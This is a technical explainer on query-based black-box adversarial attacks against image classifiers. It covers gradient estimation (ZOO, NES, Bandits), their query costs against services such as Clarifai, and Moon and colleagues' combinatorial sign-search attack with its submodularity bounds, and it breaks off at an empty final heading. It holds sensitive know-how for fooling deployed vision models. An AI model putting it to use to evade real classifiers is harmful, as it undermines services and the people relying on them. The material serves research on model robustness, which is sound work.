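# Combinatorial optimisation as an alternative to gradient estimation in black-box attacks on image classifiers

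## Attacking a classifier through its scores, and what gradient estimation costs

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list ("bagel", "grand piano" and so on). Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier that had labelled it correctly now gets it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to neural networks behaving largely like linear functions, in which many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output. If a linear function has *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the output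 moves by ε*mn*. Since *n* can be in the hundreds of thousands for an image, the output can change a lot even when ε is too small to see.

The best-known attacks decide how to change an image by using the gradient, a list that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the classifier's error grows as that value rises. Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which an attacker who can only send pictures to a service and read back scores doesn't have. Such an attacker has two broad options. Gradient estimation uses queries to approximate the gradient, then treats the approximation as exact. Discrete search doesn't use a gradient. It tries changes from a finite set, such as raising the values in one block of pixels and lowering them in another, and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. Gradient estimation attacks from 2017 and 2018 set the query counts that discrete search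 then had to beat.

### What the attacker sees and what the attacker may change

A white-box attacker has the network itself and can compute any gradient exactly, while a black-box attacker can only query the network. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku et al., 2019) defines a query as sending one input to the model and recording its answer.

A score-based attack uses the scores of all the classes, while a label-only attack (often called "decision-based") uses only the winning label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, compared the number of queries needed to attack Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and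 its probability, and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Part of the last increase arises because the attacker has to substitute for the missing score by querying 50 randomly disturbed copies of an image and measuring how often the classifier returns the desired label. In 2018 the recognition service Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack cost about $2,400.

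Those were targeted attacks, in which the attacker names the wrong class in advance. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class and is much the easier of the two. In the notation of Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, where $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for an image $x$ with true class $y$, an untargeted adversarial example is an image $\hat{x}$ that satisfies

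$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values (width times height times three colour channels), and the last condition only requires that the result still be an image. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ picks the ruler, and three are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ constraint limits the largest change to any single pixel value and lets the attacker change all of them. A budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.
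- The ℓ2 constraint limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change in one place leaves less for the rest.
- The ℓ0 constraint limits how many pixels change and says nothing about how much.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once under ℓ0 even if all three of its colour values change. They concede that none of the distances they consider matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best.

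### From a loss to a gradient step

An attacker needs a single number that measures how close a changed image $\hat{x}$ is to fooling the classifier. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the true class. The attacker tries to raise this loss. The margin loss is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, $f_y(\hat{x})-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(\hat{x})$, and the attacker tries to lower it. An untargeted attack succeeds once the margin falls below zero.

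The two losses can disagree. If the true class has probability 0.40 and the remaining 0.60 is spread thinly over hundreds of other classes, the classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. If the true class has 0.48 and one rival has 0.52, the classifier is wrong, yet the cross-entropy is only 0.73. A targeted attacker reverses both losses, raising either the probability of the chosen class or its lead over the highest-scoring other class.

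With the gradient in hand, the simplest attack is a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss $L$ as linear around the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

This formula uses only the signs of the gradient. The result is a vertex of the ℓ∞ box, except possibly at pixels that were already near black or white. Discrete search starts from the idea that the best perturbations lie at such vertices.

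Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back to the nearest permitted image, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each value to its permitted range. (The attack is called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as descending its negative.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture concerned the networks and attacks of 2017, but it explains why black-box papers use white-box PGD as their benchmark.

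### ZOO: one pixel value at a time

The obvious substitute for a gradient is to nudge each pixel value and watch the loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO* (for "zeroth order optimization", meaning optimisation from function values alone), nudge it both ways:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the image that is 1 at value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is a small probe size. Each number in the gradient costs two queries. Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which is 268,203 values, so one gradient costs 536,406 queries. Nudging each value in one direction only, and comparing every result with the same unmodified image, brings this down to 268,204. Twenty PGD steps with the two-sided version would take more than ten million queries, and at Clarifai's 2018 price even a single gradient would have cost nearly $1,300.

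ZOO therefore never computes a full gradient. It picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the slope for each (256 queries in total), updates those values and picks again. The updates use Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps separate running averages of past slopes for each value. For large images, Chen and colleagues search for a smaller perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values, 3,072 in all, and enlarge it to the image's size by interpolation. If progress stalls, they move to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. At these finer sizes they sample more often from regions where the perturbation is already large, reasoning that these are the regions that matter.

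Even with the small grid, their untargeted attacks on Inception v3 ran for up to 1,500 iterations of 256 queries each, or 384,000 queries in total.

Chen and colleagues compute the margin from logarithms of the probabilities, because a well-trained network often puts nearly all its probability on one class and the raw differences between the others then hardly change. ZOO minimises a weighted sum of the loss and the squared ℓ2 distance, with no fixed perturbation budget, so its query counts are not directly comparable with those of attacks that stop as soon as they succeed within a given ε.

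### NES: random directions

A nudge to one pixel value yields information about that value alone. Ilyas and colleagues nudged all of them at once, in random directions, with a method they took from natural evolution strategies (NES). They replace the loss at $x$ by its average over a cloud of Gaussian noise around $x$. The gradient of this average is itself an average, of noise vectors weighted by the losses they lead to, and so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. With $n$ queries arranged in opposite pairs, the estimate is

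$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i, \qquad u_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The attacker draws a random noise image $u_i$ and queries the classifier twice, once with a small multiple of $u_i$ added to the picture and once with the same multiple subtracted. The estimate $\hat{g}$ moves towards $u_i$ if adding gave the higher loss and away from it if subtracting did, in proportion to the difference. After $n$ queries, the attacker takes one PGD step along the sign of $\hat{g}$ and starts a new estimate. With $n=50$, a limit of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps.

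Such an estimate is very rough. A hundred queries cover 50 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and these directions capture on average 50/268,203 of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the estimate and the gradient is then about 0.014, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means none, so only slightly more than half of the estimated signs are correct.

The attack works partly because even a rough estimate of the gradient can be enough to fool a classifier. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) ran FGSM with deliberately corrupted gradients at a perturbation budget of 0.05. They gave a random fifth of the values the correct sign and the rest random signs, so about 60% of the signs were correct overall. A single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. NES gets well under 60% of the signs right at any one step, but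 makes up for this by taking many steps.

If the attacker knows nothing about the gradient, a cleverer estimator could get little more out of the same queries. The same paper shows that NES nearly coincides with least squares, the classical way of recovering an unknown vector from too few measurements, and that least squares has the smallest error in this situation. The intuition is sound, since random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, which makes the two formulas almost agree. But the explicit bound is much weaker than the theorem's wording suggests. For 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions, it allows a gap of 5/4 of the gradient's squared length, although the gap can never exceed one squared length anyway.

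### Bandits: reusing what the last step found

The attacker can get past this limit by using prior knowledge about the gradient. In the bandits paper, Ilyas and colleagues build two pieces of such knowledge into the estimate.

In an NES attack, the true gradients at neighbouring steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the gradient's direction changes little from one step to the next. NES discards its estimate after each step, which wastes most of the information the attacker obtained from its queries.

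The second concerns space. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. The authors averaged true gradients over square tiles, enlarged the result to the original size and found that it still pointed in much the same direction as the true gradient, even for fairly large tiles. An attacker can therefore estimate one number per tile for each colour channel. With tiles six pixels wide, a 299 × 299 image becomes a grid of roughly 50 × 50, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

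The name comes from bandit optimisation, the study of players who learn only the payoff of the move they actually made. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ at the gradient, stored at the resolution of the tiles. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ and form two variants of the guess, $v+\delta u$ and $v-\delta u$.
2. Enlarge both to full size, move the image a short distance τ along each, and query the loss at both places.
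3. Shift $v$ towards the variant with the higher loss, in proportion to the difference divided by τδ.
4. Move the image one step along the updated $v$, clip it to the budget, and keep $v$ for the next round.

Under ℓ2, the shift in the third step is plain addition. Under ℓ∞, a multiplicative rule keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1, so each entry behaves like a degree of confidence that the sign is positive. A round uses two queries, whereas an NES step uses 50 or 100. A single round gives very little information, but $v$ accumulates the results of hundreds of rounds.

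ZOO, NES and Bandits have been superseded as attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks, and the best-performing score-based method uses a surrogate model the attacker already owns. The three older methods remain the baselines against which discrete attacks were first tested.

### Settings, and what a bad one costs

Each method has parameters that the attacker must choose beforehand. The table gives published values for Inception v3. Those for ZOO come from Chen and colleagues' untargeted ℓ2 attack, and those for the other two methods come from the ℓ∞ attacks in their own papers.

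| Setting | ZOO | NES | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe size | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Queries per image step | 256 | 50 | 2 |
| Learning rate (size of an image step) | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Further settings | Adam's decay rates, weight of the loss against the distance, grid sizes | momentum | learning rate for *v* (100), exploration δ (1.0), tile width (6 pixels) |

The probe sizes of ZOO, NES and Bandits are not directly comparable. ZOO's is the change to a single value, NES's is the approximate change to every value, and Bandits' is a multiplier on a whole direction. All three methods face the same trade-off. A large probe measures how the loss curves over a distance, while the attacker wants its slope at a point. A small probe changes the scores so little that rounding or noise hides the difference, which wastes both queries. The image format can also cause rounding. Ordinary 8-bit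 images store values in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a service that accepts only such images would erase ZOO's probe.

With too few samples per step, the estimated gradient direction is close to random, and with too many, the attack reaches its query limit after a handful of steps. The learning rate also affects how many queries the attack needs. If a pixel value may change by at most 0.05, a rate of 0.01 per step reaches that maximum after five steps in a constant direction, or 500 queries at 100 per step. A rate of 0.001 takes fifty steps and 5,000 queries, which is half of a typical query limit. Too large a rate moves the image out of the region where the gradient estimate is accurate.

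Good hyperparameter values also vary with the task. Moon, An and Song (2019), who propose a discrete attack in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, retuned both baselines, NES and Bandits, when they lowered the perturbation limit ε. They reduced the image learning rate from 0.01 at ε = 0.05 to 0.005 at ε = 0.03 and 0.001 at ε = 0.01. For targeted attacks with Bandits, they changed the learning rate of the running guess from 100 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, their grid search covered 135 hyperparameter combinations for each baseline.

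An attacker who tuned this way against a paid service would pay for every trial, and published query counts don't include those trials. Tuning on one's own network avoids that cost, but the settings may not work as well on the target. When Ilyas and colleagues used their Inception v3 settings on VGG16, Bandits still beat NES under ℓ∞, but under ℓ2 it failed on 17.2% of images, compared with 11.6% for NES.

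### How to compare two attacks

The usual test limits the size of the perturbation and the number of queries, often to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and runs each attack on the same images. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to misclassify within these limits. Papers on defences more often report robust accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier has 78% accuracy without an attack, an attack with a 90% success rate leaves it with a robust accuracy of 7.8%.

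Then come the queries, as a mean or a median. The distributions have long tails, so the two can lie far apart: in Moon and colleagues' untargeted runs on ImageNet, NES needed 1,660 queries on average and 900 at the median. (NES medians tend to be round numbers because the attacker pays for a whole batch of samples at a time.)

Papers normally report query counts for successful attacks only, which can make comparisons misleading. Ilyas and colleagues report a mean of 1,735 queries for NES under ℓ∞, with success on 77.8% of the images, and 1,781 for Bandits with the time prior alone, with success on 88.4%. Bandits' mean is slightly higher because it includes hard images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 1,214 queries. If Bandits succeeded on all of those, the figures imply that it averaged about 5,900 queries on the extra images.

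Moon and colleagues describe the problem and report, alongside the ordinary mean, the mean over only the images fooled by NES, the weakest attack in their comparison. This makes the comparison nearly even but leaves out the hard images. Another option is to count each failure as the full 10,000 queries, which changes the two means above to roughly 3,570 for NES and 2,730 for Bandits. Plotting success rate against queries used avoids choosing between these averages, because it shows how many images each attack has fooled at every possible query limit. If two attacks' curves cross, their ranking depends on the limit.

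## Turning the attack into a choice of signs

FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so an attacker who estimates its magnitude at every pixel value collects information that the attack then discards. Moon and colleagues proposed searching for the signs directly. The attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value by ε. For this to work, strong perturbations must exist among the vertices of the ℓ∞ box, and the attacker must be able to find one without trying an infeasible number of combinations.

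### Why a corner should be best

Write δ for the change to the image and $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel value $i$. Close to the image $x$, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an ℓ∞ constraint, each $\delta_i$ can vary independently between −ε and +ε, so maximising the sum splits into a separate problem for each pixel value. The best choice is $\delta_i=+\epsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i=-\epsilon$ where it is negative. Where $g_i$ is zero, every choice does equally well, so some vertex of the box always attains the maximum, which is $L(x)+\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Under an ℓ2 constraint, the best change is instead proportional to the gradient, so the attacker needs the relative sizes of its components as well as their signs.

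The argument still works if the loss is not linear but is convex in each pixel value while the others stay fixed, meaning that its graph may curve upwards but never downwards. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so an attacker could start from any perturbation inside the box and move its values to an end one by one without ever lowering the loss. Some vertex is therefore at least as good as the starting point. Cross-entropy on a linear classifier meets this convexity condition, but the loss of a deep network may not. If the loss rises and then falls as one value moves from −ε to +ε, the best value lies between the two ends.

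Clipping keeps the result a valid image, so a value that is already 0 cannot go down, and a value of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02. The permitted region is still a box, so the argument about corners still holds, but some sides are shorter and the corners no longer all lie at ±ε. For a value of 0, the two ends of the permitted range are no change and +ε.

### How close real perturbations come to the corners

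Moon and colleagues checked the idea by running white-box PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 images. They attacked an adversarially trained network, whose training had included adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255. In their histogram, most of the resulting changes are at −8 or +8, and they report a similar result on ImageNet.

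PGD's results are biased toward the edges of the box, because it moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction of a sign and then clips. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, point out that a large enough step trivially sends PGD to the corners. With a step of 2ε, every value lands on an edge regardless of the loss. Moon and colleagues used a less extreme step of 2, with a budget of 8, in their attacks on this network. A value whose gradient sign never changes reaches the edge in four steps and stays there. If the sign were a coin flip at every step, the value would move among nine positions (−8, −6 and so on up to 8) and in the long run spend equal time at each, so about 22% of values would sit at ±ε by chance. A histogram concentrated at the edges is therefore evidence that the signs are fairly steady,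 but weaker evidence that points inside the box are worse.

The Frank–Wolfe method gives a cleaner test. At each step it finds the vertex that maximises the linearised loss, then moves only part of the way towards it. After $K$ steps the perturbation is a weighted average of the vertices it aimed at:

$$\delta_K = \epsilon\sum_{l=0}^{K-1}\alpha_l\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(l)}), \qquad \sum_l \alpha_l = 1,$$

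where $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient at step $l$. An average of identical vertices is that same vertex, while an average of different ones lies inside the box. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure how far inside by dividing the Euclidean length of δ by its largest possible value, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for an image with $d$ pixel values. Their first theorem gives this ratio in terms of the angles between the sign vectors. If $h_{lj}$ is the share of pixel values whose gradient sign differs between steps $l$ and $j$, it becomes

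$$\frac{\|\delta_K\|_2}{\epsilon\sqrt d}=\sqrt{1-4\sum_{l<j}\alpha_l\alpha_j h_{lj}} .$$

If two equally weighted steps disagree on 10% of the signs, 90% of the values end at ±ε, the other 10% cancel to zero, and the ratio is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. A ratio of 1 means that no sign changed along the path, so the attack did no more than FGSM would have done in one step.

They ran 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8/255, against three network architectures, each trained both normally and adversarially. The ratio came close to its maximum on the adversarially trained networks. It was clearly lower on the normally trained ones, although at least some values still came close to the full ±ε. The vertex description therefore fits robust networks well, and Moon and colleagues drew their CIFAR-10 histogram from one. On an ordinary network the gradient signs change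 during the attack because of curvature that the linear argument ignores. Vertices could still be good places to search on ordinary networks, because the Frank–Wolfe attack ends inside the box as a result of averaging, and the experiment doesn't show how a nearby vertex would have scored.

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, counted the perturbation values in 1,000 successful adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks for testing robustness, with a budget of ε = 4/255. They report in the text that 70.43% of the values were exactly ±ε, and cite this as the reason for restricting their own attack's changes to those two values. Their detailed table shows that this figure is for CIFAR-10 only. The share on ImageNet was 42.23%, and the average of the two is 56.33%. The remaining values were smaller changes in four groups, each with 6% to 9% of all values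 on CIFAR-10 and 12% to 19% on ImageNet.

Several things could account for the remaining 30% on CIFAR-10, or the 58% on ImageNet. Clipping can leave a saturated value at the end of its permitted range without it having moved by ε. A pixel value that barely affects the loss can end up anywhere in its range. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier is wrong may stop before every value reaches its limit. Some values may also sit at a real interior peak of the loss, and only this explanation would count against searching the vertices. Counting the sizes of the changes can't distinguish between these explanations, but rounding each interior value to the nearer of ±ε and querying the classifier again would.

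The attacker doesn't need the best vertex, only one that fools the classifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, start from the observation about vertices, although their attack receives only the predicted label. Citing experiments with an earlier score-based attack, they write that getting the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many vertices satisfy that condition, so an attack can succeed even if the vertex argument is far from exact.

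### The attack as a function of sets

A choice of signs is the same thing as a choice of a set. Let $V$ be the set of all $n$ pixel values, let $S$ contain those that go up, and let all the others go down. Moon and colleagues then define

$$F(S) = f\big(x+\epsilon\, s(S)\big),$$

where $s(S)$ is the list of signs, with +1 for every pixel value in $S$ and −1 for every other. For an untargeted attack $f$ is the cross-entropy of the true class. For a targeted one it is minus the cross-entropy of the chosen class. The attacker wants the set with the largest $F$, and each evaluation of $F$ costs one query.

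There are $2^n$ sets. For a full Inception v3 image, this number has more than 80,000 digits. The elements of $V$ can be blocks instead of single values. On ImageNet, the attack of Moon and colleagues starts with an 8 × 8 grid of blocks in each of the three colour channels, or 192 blocks in all, which still gives about 6 × 10⁵⁷ sets.

Sampling vertices at random takes far too many queries to be practical. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how many random vertices an attacker must draw to find one that points roughly along the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the bound gives about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1, if its unspecified constant is set to 1. This bound is very loose. If the gradient is spread over many pixel values, the normal approximation gives about 47 million draws, still thousands of times more than a typical query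 limit.

An efficient exact method is also unlikely to exist. Moon and colleagues call the problem NP-hard because exhaustive search takes $2^n$ queries, but that alone doesn't rule out faster methods. However, Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009), in *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions*, note that finding the best set is NP-hard even for a much better-behaved class of functions. Maximising functions in that class includes, as a special case, Max Cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

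What remains is local search. The attacker starts with some set, adds an element if that raises $F$, removes one if that raises $F$, and stops when no single change helps. Such a set is a local optimum. The quantity to watch is the marginal gain

$$\Delta(i\mid S)=F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S),$$

the change in loss when element $i$ flips from −ε to +ε while all the others stay as they are. Whether local search ends somewhere good depends on how the marginal gain of one element changes as other elements flip.

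### Diminishing returns, and a counterexample with two pixels

The best-behaved class with a general theory is that of submodular functions. A function $F$ is submodular if, whenever $A$ is contained in $B$ and $i$ is in neither,

$$\Delta(i\mid A)\ \ge\ \Delta(i\mid B).$$

A set function is submodular if adding an element to a set never increases the function's value by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. For example, a new security camera adds less to the total area covered when other cameras already see part of its view. Checking pairs of new elements is enough to establish submodularity. Zhou and Spanos recall in *Causal meets Submodular* (2016) that a function is submodular exactly when, for any starting set and any two new elements, the gains from adding each one separately sum to at least the gain from adding both.

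An attack loss needn't behave this way, and Moon and colleagues give a small counterexample. The "image" has two pixel values, both 0, and the budget is ε = 1. The classifier has two classes and gives the true one the probability $1/(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$. The attack loss is the cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{x_1+x_2})$. With two elements there are four sets:

| Set *S* | Changed image | Probability of the true class | Loss *F(S)* |
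|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (−1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| {1} | (+1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| {2} | (−1, +1) | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| {1, 2} | (+1, +1) | 0.12 | 2.127 |

Adding the second pixel to the empty set raises the loss from 0.127 to 0.693, a marginal gain of 0.57. Adding it after the first pixel raises the loss from 0.693 to 2.127, a gain of 1.43. Submodularity requires the second gain to be no larger than the first, so $F$ is not submodular.

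Local search still finds the best of the four sets in this example. It starts from the empty set, adds either pixel, and then adds the other.

### What a linear classifier shows

The example is a special case of something more general. Take any linear classifier with two classes, the true class $y$ and a rival $r$, and let the attack loss be the rival's lead, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. Both scores are linear in the image, so the lead is too. Call it $v\cdot x+c$, where $v$ is the difference between the two classes' weights. Then

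$$F(S)=v\cdot x+c+\epsilon\sum_{i\in S}v_i-\epsilon\sum_{i\notin S}v_i .$$

Moving element $i$ into $S$ turns one term from $-\epsilon v_i$ into $+\epsilon v_i$ and leaves everything else alone, so

$$\Delta(i\mid S)=2\epsilon v_i \quad\text{for every } S \text{ that does not contain } i.$$

The set $S$ no longer appears, so the function is additive and always satisfies the definition of submodularity with equality. The attacker can flip each element once, in any order, keeping the flips that raise the loss and undoing the others. This finds the correct sign for every element in $n+1$ queries.

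For a full Inception v3 image, $n+1$ is 268,204, the same number of queries that one-sided differences need to estimate one gradient. Switching to signs therefore saves no queries as long as the attacker treats every pixel value separately. But rounding of the image or the scores does far less damage, because at ε = 0.05 a flip changes a value by 0.1, while the two queries that ZOO compares differ by 0.0002. Each successful flip also improves the image immediately, and the attacker can stop as soon as the classifier is wrong.

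Replacing the margin with cross-entropy changes the sizes of the gains but not the decisions local search makes. With two classes, the cross-entropy of the true class is $\log(1+e^{M})$, where $M$ is the rival's lead, the additive sum from before. This function always increases with $M$, so local search finds the same optimum as it did with the margin. The curve is nearly flat while the classifier is confident in the true class, and its slope approaches 1 once the classifier is wrong, so a helpful flip raises the loss more after other helpful flips. In the two-pixel example, each flip adds 2 to $M$, taking it from −2 to 0 and then to 2, and the loss grows by 0.57 and then by 1.43. These increasing gains break submodularity. That doesn't affect local search, but it can hurt methods that treat an old gain as an upper bound on the current one, as the lazy greedy search in Moon and colleagues'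 attack does.

A third class is enough to trap local search, even if the classifier is linear. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be +1 or −1 according to whether each of two values goes up or down. Suppose rival A's lead over the true class is $s_1+s_2-2.5$ and rival B's is $-1.5(s_1+s_2)-2.5$. The attack loss is the larger of the two leads, and the attack succeeds if this loss is above zero. With both values up, the loss is −0.5. Lowering either one alone reduces it to −2.5, so a local search that flips one sign at a time stops at −0.5 and fails. Lowering both would have raised the loss to +0.5, because rival B would then lead the true class.

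In a deep network, the effect of a pixel can depend on its surroundings in the same way. This hurts local search only if flipping other elements changes the sign of an element's marginal gain, rather than just its size. Submodularity constrains the size of gains but allows them to turn from positive to negative, so it isn't quite the property an attacker would want, although it is the one for which there is a theorem.

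### The one-third guarantee

Feige and colleagues study algorithms that can learn about a function only by asking for its value at chosen sets, which is the position of a score-based attacker. They prove that if $F$ is submodular and never negative, and local search ends at $S$, then either $S$ or its complement $V\setminus S$ has at least one third of the largest possible value. Taking the better of the two is part of the algorithm. (In the three-class example it would have saved the attack, because the complement of "both up" is "both down".)

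The proof is short. Let $C$ be the best set. For a submodular function, no subset or superset of a local optimum has a higher value than the local optimum itself. Hence

$$F(S)\ge F(S\cap C),\qquad F(S)\ge F(S\cup C).$$

Submodularity also implies that $F(A)+F(B)\ge F(A\cup B)+F(A\cap B)$ for any two sets. Applying this twice, and dropping $F(V)$ and $F(\emptyset)$ because they can't be negative, gives

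$$F(S\cup C)+F(V\setminus S)\ge F(C\setminus S),\qquad F(S\cap C)+F(C\setminus S)\ge F(C).$$

Adding all four inequalities gives $2F(S)+F(V\setminus S)\ge F(C)$, so at least one of $F(S)$ and $F(V\setminus S)$ is at least $F(C)/3$.

This method's guarantee can't be better than one third. Feige and colleagues show this with a network of four nodes and one-way links from a to b, b to c, c to b and c to d. The value of a set is the number of links leaving it, which is a submodular function. The maximum is 3, reached by {a, c}. Local search can stop at {a, b}, which has value 1, because no single change improves it, and its complement also has value 1. The two-pixel example shows that local search can still find the exact optimum of a function that isn't submodular.

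Other algorithms do better. Feige and colleagues reach two fifths of the maximum with a randomised method, and *A Deterministic Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* (2015) gives a deterministic method with the same ratio. A survey, *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011), describes a randomised local method that achieves one half. Feige and colleagues prove that any method with a ratio better than one half needs exponentially many queries.

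A guarantee of a third of the maximum may be of little use to an attacker. A set chosen by coin flips already reaches a quarter of the maximum on average, by another theorem in the same paper. The guarantee also requires that $F$ never be negative. Moon and colleagues note that one can always add a constant to $F$ to satisfy this, but the constant counts towards the third. Suppose the classifier is linear with two classes, the loss is the margin, and the constant brings the lowest value of $F$ to zero. The value for the untouched image is then exactly halfway between the lowest and the highest, so an attack that reached only a third of the maximum would leave the classifier favouring the correct class more strongly than before.

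Targeted attacks have the same problem. Suppose the cross-entropy of the target class is 10 at the worst vertex and 0.1 at the best. Adding 10 to the negated cross-entropy makes the largest value of $F$ 9.9. A third of that corresponds to a cross-entropy of 6.7, which gives the target class a probability of about 0.1%. The guarantee is more useful in an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, which is never negative and needs no constant. If the loss is 10 at the best vertex, a third of that loss corresponds to a probability below 4% for the true class, and the classifier will usually be wrong.

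In any case, the theorem allows too many queries for a practical attack. Its bound is on the order of $n^3\log n$ evaluations, which is about 37 million for 192 blocks, ignoring constant factors.

### The guarantee without submodularity

Since attack losses aren't submodular, Moon and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for functions that are nearly so. They measure the departure with the submodularity index, which Zhou and Spanos had introduced for a different problem, choosing which of many data streams best predict another. For pairs of elements the index is

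$$\lambda=\min_{A,\,i,\,j}\Big[\Delta(i\mid A)+\Delta(j\mid A)-\big(F(A\cup\{i,j\})-F(A)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ is any set and $i$ and $j$ are any two elements outside it. The bracket compares what the two elements contribute separately with what they contribute together. If λ is zero or positive, the function is submodular. If it is negative, its size is the worst excess that any pair shows against any background. In the two-pixel example there is only one pair and one background, and λ = 0.566 + 0.566 − 2.000 = −0.87.

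Repeating the earlier proof and paying for every use of diminishing returns gives

$$2F(S)+F(V\setminus S)\ \ge\ F(C)+\xi\lambda,$$

$$\xi=\binom{|S\setminus C|}{2}+\binom{|C\setminus S|}{2}+|V\setminus(S\cup C)|\cdot|S|+|C\setminus S|\cdot|S\cap C| .$$

So either $S$ or its complement has an $F$ value of at least a third of $F(C)+\xi\lambda$, provided that this sum isn't negative. When λ = 0, the result reduces to the theorem of Feige and colleagues.

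The bound is weak because ξ is large. The attack starts with 192 blocks on ImageNet. If $S$ and $C$ each contain 96 of them and share 48, the first two terms of ξ are 1,128 each, the third is 48 × 96 = 4,608 and the fourth is 48 × 48 = 2,304. The total is 9,168, exactly half of the 18,336 pairs of blocks, and the bound assumes that each of these pairs is as bad as the worst one. If the best vertex has a cross-entropy of 10, the right-hand side reaches zero at λ = −0.0011. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee if even one pair of blocks, against one of an enormous number of backgrounds, adds 0.0011 more to the loss together than separately.

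Even a linear classifier fails this test. Suppose it has two classes and 192 blocks of equal influence, half of which should go up and half down. Suppose also that the rival class trails by 5 on the clean image and leads by 10 at the best vertex, so each flip moves its lead by 30/192, or 0.156. Cross-entropy curves most where the two classes are level, and there two helpful flips gain about 0.0061 more together than they do separately. Local search finds the best vertex, $S=C$. But ξ is 96 × 96 = 9,216, so the penalty is about 56 and the guaranteed value is a third of 10 − 56, which is negative. The theorem is correct, but it gives no information even for the easiest classifier, so it can't explain why the method works on hard ones.

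It would also be difficult to check λ for a real network because, as Zhou and Spanos observe, computing the index directly means taking a minimum over all backgrounds. Testing random pairs can reveal a bad value but cannot rule one out. Moon and colleagues also run the attack with a single pass of additions and removals at each block size, so it may stop before it reaches the local optimum that the theorem assumes.

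### Greedy and local search beside PGD

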